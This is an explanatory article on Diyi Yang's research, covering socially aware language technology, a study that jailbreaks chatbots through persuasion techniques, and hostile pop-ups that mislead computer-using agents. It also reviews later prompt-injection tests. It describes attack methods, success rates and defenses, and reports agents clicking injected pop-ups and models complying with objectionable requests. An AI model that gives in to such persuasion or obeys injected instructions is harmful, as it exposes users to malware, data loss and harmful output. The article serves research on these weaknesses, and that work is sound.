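# Diyi Yang on the social risks of language models, persuasion and the weaknesses of AI agents

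## Diyi Yang and the idea of socially aware language technology

Diyi Yang is a computer scientist who studies language technology as something people use with one another. She has been an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University since September 2022, after three years at Georgia Tech and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and she still held that post in November 2026. She leads the Social and Language Technologies Lab, or SALT Lab, whose recent projects include an audit of what workers want from AI and a system for training counselors. Her main field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that gets machines to handle human language. She combines it with social science and with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. In a CS224U podcast episode (2022), Yang said that NLP researchers care more about whether annotators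 agree on an answer, while interaction researchers care more about what users need, and she placed herself "in the middle".

A few terms recur in her work on safety. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue and produce text, and today's chatbots run on such models. After this initial training, developers give the model safety training, which teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak gets the model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. A computer-using agent is an AI system that reads a screen and clicks and types to carry out a task for a user.

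Researchers who study attacks on such systems usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that they count as successful. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what they count as an attempt. If a single try works 10 percent of the time and the tries are independent, ten tries at the same request will work at least once about 65 percent of the time. The same attack can therefore have a success rate of 10 percent if the researchers count each try, or about 65 percent if they count each request and allow ten tries.

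Yang co-authored a study on persuading chatbots to break their rules and another on agents that click on hostile pop-ups. Before either study, she had made the broader claim that language systems go wrong because their builders don't take people into account.

### The argument

Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024) make that claim most fully in *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies*, a position paper that relies on argument and earlier studies and contains no new experiments. Yang's co-authors are Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University, David Jurgens of the University of Michigan and Barbara Plank of LMU Munich. *Computational Linguistics* published the final version in June 2025 as *Socially Aware Language Technologies*.

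Yang and her three co-authors argue that biased output, poor evaluation and harmful replies have a common cause, which is neglect of the social setting in which people use language. Translation software can make a message from a 20-year-old German woman read as if a 75-year-old American man had written it. A chatbot can tell a suicidal user to go ahead. Both outputs may be fluent, and a test that checks only grammar or information content will miss the problem.

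On this view, progress on linguistic tasks does not supply the social awareness that language technology lacks. Yang and her co-authors appeal to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that what people find easy tends to be hard for machines, and the reverse. They count social awareness, like physical movement, among the things that come easily to people. NLP researchers spent years on problems they could solve without it, such as parsing sentences, so higher scores on those problems are little evidence that a system has it.

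In the 2022 interview, Yang recalled that her group found a strong bias against dialect while working on hate-speech detection. A system might flag a harmless post as abusive because of how its writer spoke. The group then took GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and used rules to rewrite its sentences in the grammar of African American English. Six people recruited through Dataworks, an Atlanta organization that trains and hires data workers, joined co-design sessions, and native speakers checked the rewritten sentences. Existing models did markedly worse on the rewritten tests, and adapting the models did not close the gap. Removing certain words from consideration reduced the disparity in detecting hate speech, but not in detecting abusive or offensive language. Yang acknowledged that the rules covered little beyond grammar and that some of the speakers found the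 sentences awkward.

Yang and colleagues conclude from this diagnosis that social awareness needs its own data, tasks and tests. The data should come from many communities, including speakers of dialects and low-resource languages, older adults and people with cognitive impairments. The tests should include context and interaction, which standalone multiple-choice questions leave out. Because norms change, developers should keep monitoring and revising a system after release.

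The weakest step in the argument is the claim of a common cause, which the paper illustrates with examples but does not test against rival explanations. A skeptic could say that the models in the dialect case had seen too little African American English, and that more text would fix the problem without any theory of social life. The definition of social awareness is also loose. It is "the ability to be aware of" social factors, contexts and dynamics, which is close to circular. A socially aware system should show emotional intelligence, social intelligence, cultural competence *or* perspective-taking, and that "or" makes it hard to say when a system has failed.

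### Factors, interaction and implication

The framework has three layers, with social factors at the core, social interaction around them and social implication on the outside. The core comes from Hovy and Yang's *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language* (2021). They complained that NLP treats language only as information, much as economists before the 1970s treated people as perfectly rational, and listed seven overlapping social factors.

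| Social factor | What it covers | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Age, gender, class, dialect, personality | "Howdy" marks a speaker as Texan |
| Receiver | Who hears or reads the message | A child asks where the sun goes at night and gets a lecture on celestial mechanics |
| Social relation | Friendship, rivalry, rank | Close friends joke with a word that would be abuse from a stranger |
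| Context | Language, setting, occasion, topic | Denying that you ever smuggled live animals is odd, unless someone has just asked |
| Social norms | Shared rules of acceptable conduct | A eulogy is expected to say too much |
| Culture and ideology | Customs, values, beliefs | "Please" to a close friend is normal in North American English and awkward in Arabic-speaking cultures |
| Communicative goal | What the speaker wants to achieve | Someone recruiting for a project plays up the payoff and skips the difficulties |

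Hovy and Yang draw on the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how people can mean something other than what they say. Grice held that people in a conversation expect each other to be truthful, informative enough, relevant and clear. When a speaker openly breaks one of these expectations, the listener looks for another meaning. For example, we hear "Take your time, I love waiting for you" as sarcasm because it is so unlikely to be true. There is some evidence that modeling social factors helps. Hovy and Yang cite a 2020 study by Radfar and colleagues in which information about who was friends with whom improved hate-speech detection by up to 5 percent.

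Social interaction, the middle layer, covers what happens between people and around the system, such as who holds power, whom users trust and what they expect. Social implication is the effect on society, from misinformation to lost jobs and gains in productivity. Yang and colleagues assign responsibility for this layer mainly to designers, but also to the models, which they say should be able to reason about the consequences of their outputs. They see early work on teaching models to decline harmful requests as a first step.

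*Taarof*, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, shows how the layers fit together. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests LLMs on the custom, and one of the situations behind it is a shopkeeper insisting that the customer need not pay. Suppose a traveler in Tehran asks a phone assistant what the shopkeeper said. "He says you don't have to pay" is an accurate translation but bad advice. To do better, the assistant must draw on the social factors: a seller is speaking to a customer at the till, in a culture where the offer is a courtesy and the customer is expected to insist on paying.

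Interaction includes the relationships among the traveler, the shopkeeper and the assistant. The traveler cannot check the translation and so depends on it, and the shopkeeper will judge the traveler by what happens next. A good assistant would explain the custom and suggest offering the money again. It would also have to follow the exchange, since a shopkeeper who keeps refusing may mean it. The implications appear when thousands of travelers use the same assistant. Translating literally would cost shopkeepers money and make visitors look like thieves, while treating every Iranian kindness as a formality would spread a stereotype.

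### Neighboring ideas

Yang and her co-authors distinguish social awareness from similar research programs, including personalization and computational social science. Personalization fits a system to one person, such as a traveler who prefers short answers. Social awareness concerns the wider groups and settings people belong to, and it does not require complete knowledge of any user. Computational social science uses computers to learn about society. A researcher who collected shop conversations to find out when Iranians use *taarof* would be doing computational social science, whether or not any assistant improved as a result.

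Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, feel and intend. It would help the assistant work out that the shopkeeper expects a refusal. The paper describes research on theory of mind as an attempt to mimic how humans understand other minds, whereas social awareness means adapting to the setting and to how an interaction develops.

Human-centered design is the idea closest to social awareness, but it is mostly a process. In Stanford HAI's interview *Diyi Yang* (2023), Yang said it belongs in every stage, from formulating the task and collecting the data to evaluation and deployment. Developers who train a model on human feedback, for instance, should ask whose feedback it is and who benefits. The same process could be used to design software with no social awareness, such as a spreadsheet. Social awareness is chiefly a property of the system, although Yang and her coauthors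 want designers to have it as well. A 2026 survey of human-centered LLMs brings the two ideas closer together.

Socially aware language technology is harder to separate from human-like AI. Yang and colleagues call current models "language factories" that lack the faculties behind human speech, and they concede that human social awareness is hard to replicate. But they also want systems to respond to social cues "in a more human-like manner". The most charitable reading is that they want human-like competence and make no claim about human-like experience.

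### Do current models already have it?

Yang and colleagues warn that strong performance by LLMs may create only a "superficial impression" of social awareness. Many of the tasks in which LLMs excel don't need social awareness, and psychological tests change their meaning when a machine takes them. A person's answers to a theory-of-mind test reflect complex inner workings, while an LLM produces likely words. Personality questionnaires are also poor evidence, because models answer them inconsistently. Yang and colleagues argue that even when human and machine answers match, the causes are very different, and that it is "unclear" whether LLMs would develop social capabilities without explicit modeling.

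The point about likely words is too broad. If it disqualifies a good answer on a theory-of-mind test, it does the same on any test, including the new ones the authors call for. Their own definition refers to abilities that a system should demonstrate, so behavior has to count as evidence.

An obvious objection is that bigger models, trained on more text, may pick up social competence without any special effort. The best evidence for this comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. The researchers combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of these for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, to estimate the average rating for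 every scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the human averages and came closer to them than any single participant's ratings did. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to guess an average while each participant gave a personal rating. A participant who knew the norm but disagreed with it would score as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are mostly reports of a perceived shared standard, which seems right for belching in church but less so for kissing at the movies. They also distinguish the skill they measured from genuine social understanding. The models shared systematic errors, and some of GPT-4.5's were strange. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, where people gave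 7.72, and reading in church at 2.73, where people gave 6.43. The result also doesn't show that scale alone made the models accurate, because commercial chatbots are also trained on human feedback.

Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs lack social awareness across the board. For one factor, norms, in one country, general-purpose models already predict the consensus better than nearly all of that country's people. The study did not test interaction, since nobody in it had to respond to anyone.

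Later tests only partly fill that gap. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared 18 models with three groups of people on 15 cognitive functions. The models tended to lag in self-awareness and in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and some of these functions did not improve in step with overall scores. That counts against the idea that scale improves all abilities evenly, although self-awareness is different from understanding other people. In *NICE* (2026), five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ranked three possible responses to each of 137 social situations, and experts had set the correct order in advance. Ranking allows finer distinctions than right-or-wrong questions, but the test still uses the static format that Yang and her co-authors distrust. In October 2026, *SocialArena* (2026) still described the social intelligence of current LLMs as an open question.

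There is less evidence from live interaction, and it is less favorable to the models. Stanford HAI reported in June 2026 that two AI coding models working together did worse than one working alone. Coordinating on software is a narrow social task, but it requires each model to keep track of the other. Yang had said in the 2022 interview that what is appropriate depends so heavily on context that models cannot learn it from a fixed data set, and may have to learn by interacting with people and getting feedback.

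Yang and colleagues list the dangers that success would bring. A system built to read social cues may misread a culture or enforce a bias. It may also violate privacy, a risk that begins with the training data. Hovy and Yang had already noted that modeling speakers, receivers and their relations requires demographic and network information, some of it legally protected, and that even anonymized records can contain clues to identity. People may come to rely on such a system too much or settle into echo chambers, and bad actors may use it to spread misinformation.

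Chris Potts, the Stanford professor who interviewed Yang in 2022, raised another worry about models that learn from social contact. The adaptivity that might make them sympathetic would also let them manipulate people in highly customized ways, and let people manipulate them. Yang agreed that there were dangers and proposed controlling the learning by deciding in advance which actions to reward and which the model should avoid. She called this "a very early stage idea".

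## Persuading a chatbot to break its rules

Potts had worried that people would manipulate models that learn from social contact, but chatbots without such training were already open to manipulation. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) reworded harmful requests using everyday persuasion techniques and got three widely used models to answer nearly all of them, given enough attempts. Yang is the fourth of the paper's six authors. Yi Zeng and Hongpeng Lin led the work, and Ruoxi Jia and Weiyan Shi supervised it. The team posted the paper in January 2024 and published it that August. They tested models from 2023, so the success rates are for systems that are now old.

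### From machine to conversation partner

Earlier jailbreak research mostly treated a model as a machine to hack. One well-known attack, GCG, adds a computed string of gibberish to a request. Other attacks treat the model as a follower of instructions and ask it to play a role or enter an invented world. Zeng and colleagues instead treated the model as a participant in a conversation that might respond to reasons, emotion or the speaker's standing. An earlier example of this approach was the "grandma exploit", an emotional appeal that a Reddit user made to get a dangerous answer from a chatbot. Persuasive messages read like normal English, so a filter that looks for gibberish will miss them.

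The team drew on psychology, communication research, sociology, marketing and NLP to compile a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques, grouped into 15 strategies. The strategies include appeals to evidence, credibility, social norms and emotion, as well as threats and deception. Each technique has a name, a definition and an example of its use in urging someone to quit smoking.

The taxonomy also separates ethical from unethical techniques, according to whether they harm the person being persuaded. That test works for the smoker but less well for a chatbot, because the harm from a jailbreak falls on other people. For example, giving reasons is an ethical technique by this test, but someone can use it to ask a chatbot for help with a fraud.

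### GPT-3.5 and 33,600 reworded requests

The first target was GPT-3.5, which was OpenAI's most popular model at the time. OpenAI's usage policies listed 14 categories of forbidden use, and the team had GPT-4 write three harmful requests for each, 42 in all. The team trained a program to reword each request 20 times with each of the 40 techniques, which produced 33,600 versions. Three annotators checked 240 of these and found that 93 percent applied the intended technique correctly.

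GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but answered some of the reworded ones in every category. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Some pairings of technique and category succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Each technique's effectiveness varied by category. One technique worked well on requests for legal help but much less well on political campaigning, while another showed the reverse pattern. A developer who blocked a single technique would therefore protect some categories and leave others exposed.

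Persuasion may not explain all of these successes, because rewording can change the question. Many people would happily explain how a common scam works to someone who wants to protect elderly relatives. Several of the successful answers printed in the paper read like encyclopedia entries, and one lists misleading claims about a senator's voting record with a correction beside each. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the same information can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it, and that people can find some of it through an ordinary search. They leave open whether the answers would do harm in the real world.

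### What 92 percent means

The team next tested five models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an existing collection. For each request, an improved version of the rewording program tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the judge reported a success. A trial was one run through all 40 techniques.

Within three trials, the persuasion attack succeeded on 68 percent of requests to Llama-2 (a small open model from Meta), 86 percent to GPT-3.5 and 88 percent to GPT-4. It succeeded on none of the requests to Claude 1 and Claude 2, two models from Anthropic. Within ten trials, the rates for the first three models rose to 92, 94 and 92 percent. PAIR, a rival method in which a second model keeps revising the request, succeeded on 30, 42 and 54 percent of requests to those three models with a similar number of attempts, and on 4 percent of requests to each Claude model.

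Ten trials allow up to 400 attempts per request. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, all 400 would fail for about 2 percent of requests (0.99⁴⁰⁰), and the other 98 percent would succeed at least once. The headline figure is therefore compatible with a model that refuses 99 out of 100 persuasive messages.

In the real attempts, most requests succeeded fairly early and a few were much harder. If every attempt on GPT-4 had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 1.8 percent for 88 percent of requests to succeed within 120 attempts. At that rate, nearly every request would have succeeded by the 400th attempt, but four of the 50 had not.

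The 92 percent figure means that a persistent attacker with an automated tool could get almost any of these requests answered at least once, and one harmful answer may be enough. It does not show that a persuasive message usually works, or that an ordinary user would have much success with one. It also doesn't separate the effect of persuasion from that of repetition, because the paper's comparisons don't include sending the plain request 400 times.

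Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran something close to that missing comparison in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They sent Llama-2 the same set of 50 requests 100 times, unaltered. Half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer according to their strictest automated judge, and 42 percent did according to a rough check by hand. The settings and the judge differ from those of the persuasion study, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. Still, repetition could account for a good part of the 68 percent on Llama-2.

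A judge's mistakes also matter more when there are many attempts. If a judge wrongly passed one harmless answer in 200, then 400 attempts would produce at least one false success for about 87 percent of requests. GPT-4 evidently did not mistake plain refusals for harmful answers, since it judged up to 6,000 answers from each Claude model and reported no successes. But it may still have overrated vague or useless answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the evaluation methods of the time overstated success compared with human judgment, and that attacks that got past a model's safety training tended to make its answers worse.

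Later tests of the persuasion method gave very different success rates. When Nguyen and colleagues tried five of the techniques on three small open models, the average success rate was 52.7 percent under one judge and 6.7 percent under another. In *HarmBench* (2024), a standardized comparison of attacks, a different five-technique version succeeded on 17.0 percent of requests to GPT-4, compared with 20.9 percent for simply asking. The requests and the rewording program were different, so this does not refute the original result, but it suggests that the original rates depended heavily on the team's trained program and its large number of attempts.

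### Defenses

The main text of the paper reports tests of seven existing defenses. Several make small random changes to a message, which can break a string of gibberish but leave an argument intact. The most effective defense for GPT-4 has another model rephrase each message, but persuasion still had a success rate of 60 percent within ten trials.

The paper's own defenses, described in an appendix, did better. The simplest is a standing instruction that tells the model it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The others use a second model to reduce each message to its core question. The chatbot then receives a plain harmful request, which it usually refuses.

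| Defense | Success on Llama-2 | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 | GPT-4's helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rephrasing the message | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Untrained summarizer | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Trained summarizer | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The trained summarizer nearly eliminated the attack but greatly reduced helpfulness, presumably because ordinary messages also lose detail when shortened. It had been trained on examples of the same attack, but it also stopped role-play attacks it had never seen, including hundreds that had worked on Claude 2. The instruction reduced GPT-4's helpfulness very little and would have been more sensible for many products.

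These defenses also weakened GCG's gibberish attack. Zeng and colleagues take this as a hint that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that summarizing a prompt removes everything but the question, including gibberish, and that telling a model to stand firm may make it warier in general.

### The case for publishing

Zeng and colleagues argue that people were already persuading chatbots to misbehave, so researchers needed to understand the weakness to fix it. They informed Meta and OpenAI of their findings. They released the taxonomy but withheld the trained rewording program, and they shared the jailbreak data and training details only with researchers whose applications they approved.

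They also consider the risk of widespread misuse fairly low, because most people find persuasion hard and would struggle to reword harmful requests in bulk. This fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which stresses the danger from millions of non-expert users. The experiments support the lower estimate better, because the attacker was a trained program with up to 400 attempts.

Others built their own versions of the withheld program. *HarmBench*, which appeared a month after the paper was first posted, included one. By 2026 the method had become a routine safety check, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 50 persuasive requests as one of several benchmarks.

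### Persuasion on newer models

The psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose research on influence is one of the taxonomy's sources, has since helped test that research on models. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried seven of his persuasion principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Across 28,000 conversations, using them raised the model's compliance with objectionable requests from about 33 to 72 percent.

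The team now describes that study as preliminary. Its replacement, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), covers 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The requests concerned regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that made the same request without the persuasion principle. The models complied with 35.3 percent of the control prompts and 51.3 percent of the persuasive ones.

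This is better evidence that social cues matter than anything in the 2024 study. Each conversation counts once, so repetition cannot explain the 16-point difference, and the request itself stays the same. The effect was positive for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant for 19. The 35.3 percent figure is a poor guide to how often these models refuse in general, because the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

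Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn human patterns of deference and reciprocity from their training text, and that training on human feedback then rewards agreeable behavior. They conclude that reasoning makes models more resistant but not immune. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a user was flattering them. The comparison with the older model is rough, however, because the two studies used different requests.

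The original study used English, and Yang has long argued for testing systems in more languages. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) adapted six techniques from the taxonomy to Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi and tried them on five open models, with one attempt per prompt. Four of the models gave harmful answers more than 70 percent of the time in at least one language. Mondal and colleagues warn that a low rate may mean the model was too weak in that language to give a coherent answer.

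Zeng and colleagues also studied only single messages, although people usually persuade each other over several turns. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues had one model spend five turns pressing another to write an essay against scientific or historical consensus. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote such an essay in 51 percent of conversations, Qwen3.5 in 24 percent and Grok 4.20 in 11 percent.

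Results varied greatly by topic. Opus 4.7 wrote a creationist essay in all 30 conversations on that subject, but the three models together wrote only one Holocaust-denial essay in 90 conversations. Some figures were low because the attacking model would not argue the case. The high figures also need careful reading, because Opus 4.7 often labeled its climate-denial essays as one-sided and the judge still counted them as successes.

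### Are more capable models easier to persuade?

Zeng and colleagues proposed that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they understand persuasion better, but their evidence for this is weak. After three trials, persuasion had worked on GPT-4 for only one more request out of 50 than on GPT-3.5, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was one request ahead. They also say that defenses work less well on GPT-4, but three of the seven defenses in the main text left GPT-3.5 more exposed than GPT-4.

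Claude 2 was far more capable than Llama-2, yet persuasion never worked on it in three trials. The authors restrict their claim to model families that are susceptible in the first place, so Claude doesn't refute it, but the remaining evidence comes mainly from two models made by one company. They suggest that Claude may owe its resistance to training on feedback from an AI model, which would mean that training matters more than capability.

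Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested the question on a much larger scale, with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They used four attack methods, including a version of the persuasion attack, and measured capability with a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, which again suggests that safety training matters. The trend combines all four methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion.

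Research on persuading models to change their stated beliefs, rather than to answer harmful requests, has found mixed results on whether larger models are harder to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger models and reasoning models are less readily persuaded. But in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), a small Qwen model resisted persuasion better than a model ten times its size from the same family, by 16.8 percentage points.

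These results give little support to the idea that capability by itself makes a model easier to persuade. They give more support to the worry that a chatbot able to withstand today's attackers may become easier to jailbreak when stronger models come out, even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers, and in the five-turn experiment Opus 4.7 was both the best persuader and the easiest to persuade.

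## Computer-using agents that click on hostile pop-ups

A misled computer-using agent can install malware or hand over its user's data, whereas a chatbot that gives in to persuasion writes something it shouldn't. Zhang, Yu and Yang found in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024) that agents built on that year's leading models clicked on hostile pop-ups in 86 percent of the steps in which one appeared. Yanzhe Zhang of Georgia Tech led the work, and Yang was the senior author. They posted the paper in November 2024 and published it at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Newer models have since overtaken all those in the study, so its figures are out of date.

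### How an agent uses a computer

A computer-using agent works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it with the user's request to a vision-language model, an LLM that also accepts images. The model writes a short note about what to do next, then an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing some text. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a step limit.

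Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of this setup. In one, the model received only the screenshot and had to work out where each button was. In the other, every clickable item in the screenshot had a numbered tag, and the model also received a text description of the screen. In this second version, a pop-up's text could therefore reach the model twice, in the screenshot and in the description.

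The model receives both the user's request and a stranger's advertisement as input, and it has to work out whose instructions to follow. This requires identifying the speaker, one of Hovy and Yang's seven social factors.

Earlier attacks on agents mostly hid their instructions in a page's code or altered images too subtly for people to notice. Zhang and colleagues made their pop-ups visible and deliberately suspicious. They reasoned that an experienced person would ignore such a pop-up and carry on, so an agent working with little or no supervision should do the same. This is a fair standard for an unsupervised agent, but Zhang and colleagues assumed that people would meet it, even though they also pointed out that people need training to recognize phishing emails.

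### What the agents clicked on

The team tested agents on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop work, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, which uses websites. Agents had up to 15 steps for a desktop task and 30 for a web task. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A pop-up appeared at every step where the screen had room for one, and each such step counted as one attempt. In the standard attack, the attacker knew what the user had asked for.

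The models' click rates on the pop-ups ranged from 62 percent, for GPT-4o on the web tasks, to 100 percent, for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks with screenshots alone. Average task success fell from about 35 to 18 percent, a relative drop of 47 percent.

That average combines a large drop in success on the desktop, from about 25 to 5 percent, with a smaller one on the web, from 53 to 46 percent. More than half of the web tasks needed five steps or fewer, so an agent could waste most of its 30 steps and still finish.

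Further tests used GPT-4 Turbo for the desktop and GPT-4o for the web. The table shows how often the agent clicked on a pop-up, as a share of the steps in which one appeared.

| Condition | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, tagged screen | Web, tagged screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Blank pop-up | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Attacker guesses the user's task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
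| Agent told to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
| Agent given a more specific warning | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

Agents almost never clicked on blank pop-ups, so it was the text that misled them. Even so, GPT-4o completed only 38 of the 72 web tasks with blank pop-ups, compared with 46 on a clean screen and 33 under the standard attack. Clutter alone may account for 8 of the 13 tasks lost under the attack, although chance could explain part of such a small difference.

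Click rates fell by an average of 61 percent in relative terms when the attacker had to guess the user's task from what was on the screen. But a generic message unrelated to the task still drew clicks in 90 percent of steps from the desktop agent that saw only screenshots, compared with 1 percent from the web agent.

Zhang and colleagues also read the notes that agents wrote before acting. Many of the misled agents mentioned the pop-up and stopped considering other options. But some wrote down the right action and then clicked in the wrong place. One agent looking up flights wrote that it would click on the departure field, then clicked somewhere else. A safeguard that only checked the agent's notes for suspicious reasoning would miss these cases.

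### Warnings, steps and tasks

Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups barely changed how often it clicked on them. The authors suspect that the models could not tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen. A more specific warning, which also covered instructions to click, reduced clicks by about a quarter on average. Most of the reduction came from the screenshot-only agent, and the web agent's click rate hardly changed. Such a warning could also lead an agent to ignore legitimate instructions. Labeling the pop-ups as advertisements left click rates above 55 percent.

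Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but small chances of a click again added up over many steps. When the team varied the attack slightly against this defense, GPT-4 Turbo clicked in 10.4 percent of steps and at least once in 44 percent of tasks. If the clicks had been independent, about 81 percent of 15-step tasks would have included one. Since many desktop tasks ran to the 15-step limit, the clicks were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

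For a user, the rate per task usually matters most, since a single click can be enough to install malware. In the experiment, clicking only used up a step, so the authors argue that the drop in task success greatly understates the danger. Because the clicks had no other effect, they also did not observe any actual harm, or whether an agent would have noticed its mistake and stopped.

The study has other limits. Open models were still poor at computer tasks, so the team tested only closed ones, which made it harder to find out why the attack worked. The tasks were easy enough that agents could often complete them, which made the damage measurable but left harder work untested. The team also did not combine the pop-ups with the persuasion techniques from Yang's earlier study, so a more determined attacker might have done better.

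Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers should train agents to recognize hostile content and prioritize legitimate instructions, much as employers train staff to spot phishing. They also concluded that people should watch agents carefully as they work. This second recommendation is harder to follow because much of an agent's appeal is that it can work unsupervised.

### Have agents improved?

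Tests of slightly newer models in 2025 found similar weaknesses. In *RiOSWorld* (2025), Jingyi Yang (not Diyi Yang), Shao and colleagues tested ten models on 492 risky tasks, 50 of which involved pop-ups or advertisements. On average, agents showed an intention to do the risky thing in 90.3 percent of the pop-up tasks and did it in 57.2 percent. Both figures count a task if even one step was unsafe. The team had dropped many tasks that rarely caused trouble, so these are not estimates of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

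*RiOSWorld* reports that agents often tried to close a pop-up but missed the small "X" and clicked the pop-up instead. Safety training wouldn't necessarily fix poor aim. These misses also make the 90 percent figure harder to interpret, since the AI judge may have counted some attempts to close a pop-up as risky intentions. GPT-4.1 showed a risky intention in 96 percent of tasks but completed the risky action in only 14 percent.

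Pop-ups can cause trouble even when they aren't malicious. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added nine everyday disruptions to OSWorld, including ordinary pop-ups, accidental clicks and lost network connections. Pop-ups cut the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for computer use, from 24.2 to 10.3 percent. The model sometimes clicked on a pop-up that wasn't covering the button it needed.

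Sun and colleagues then trained this model on disrupted screens and added a second model to watch for changes. Success with pop-ups rose to 21.5 percent, compared with 27.8 percent on a clean screen. This supports the advice to train agents for such conditions, but the training tasks came from the same benchmark, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar disruptions. The general-purpose models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and did badly even on clean screens, so their results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

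The best evidence on newer agents comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Hostile pop-ups are one form of prompt injection. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 63 percent with 100 attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92 percent.

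In early 2026, AI agents were still particularly vulnerable to attack when they operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's safety tests. When the model worked through a screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

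Test results for browser agents improved sharply by the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, released that July. In a broader Gray Swan test, they succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, describes the new model as the company's most robust yet on an external test of prompt injection.

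Some of this progress comes from safeguards around the model. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, improved safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. The September results also reflect a safeguard that can pass a blocked request to an older model. A developer who uses the same model without these safeguards may get a less secure agent.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 86 percent from 2024, because none of them is a click rate for pop-ups and they count attempts differently. Still, they make it very unlikely that the best browser agents remain so easy to mislead. The evidence for agents that control a whole desktop is less reassuring. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

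### Agents that leak private information

Even without an attacker, an agent can do harm by telling the wrong person something true. Suppose John asks an agent to help him email his manager, and the agent finds a lunch with a recruiter on John's calendar. If the agent mentions the lunch in the email, John could lose his job. Mentioning it might be fine if he had already talked about it in a meeting with the manager.

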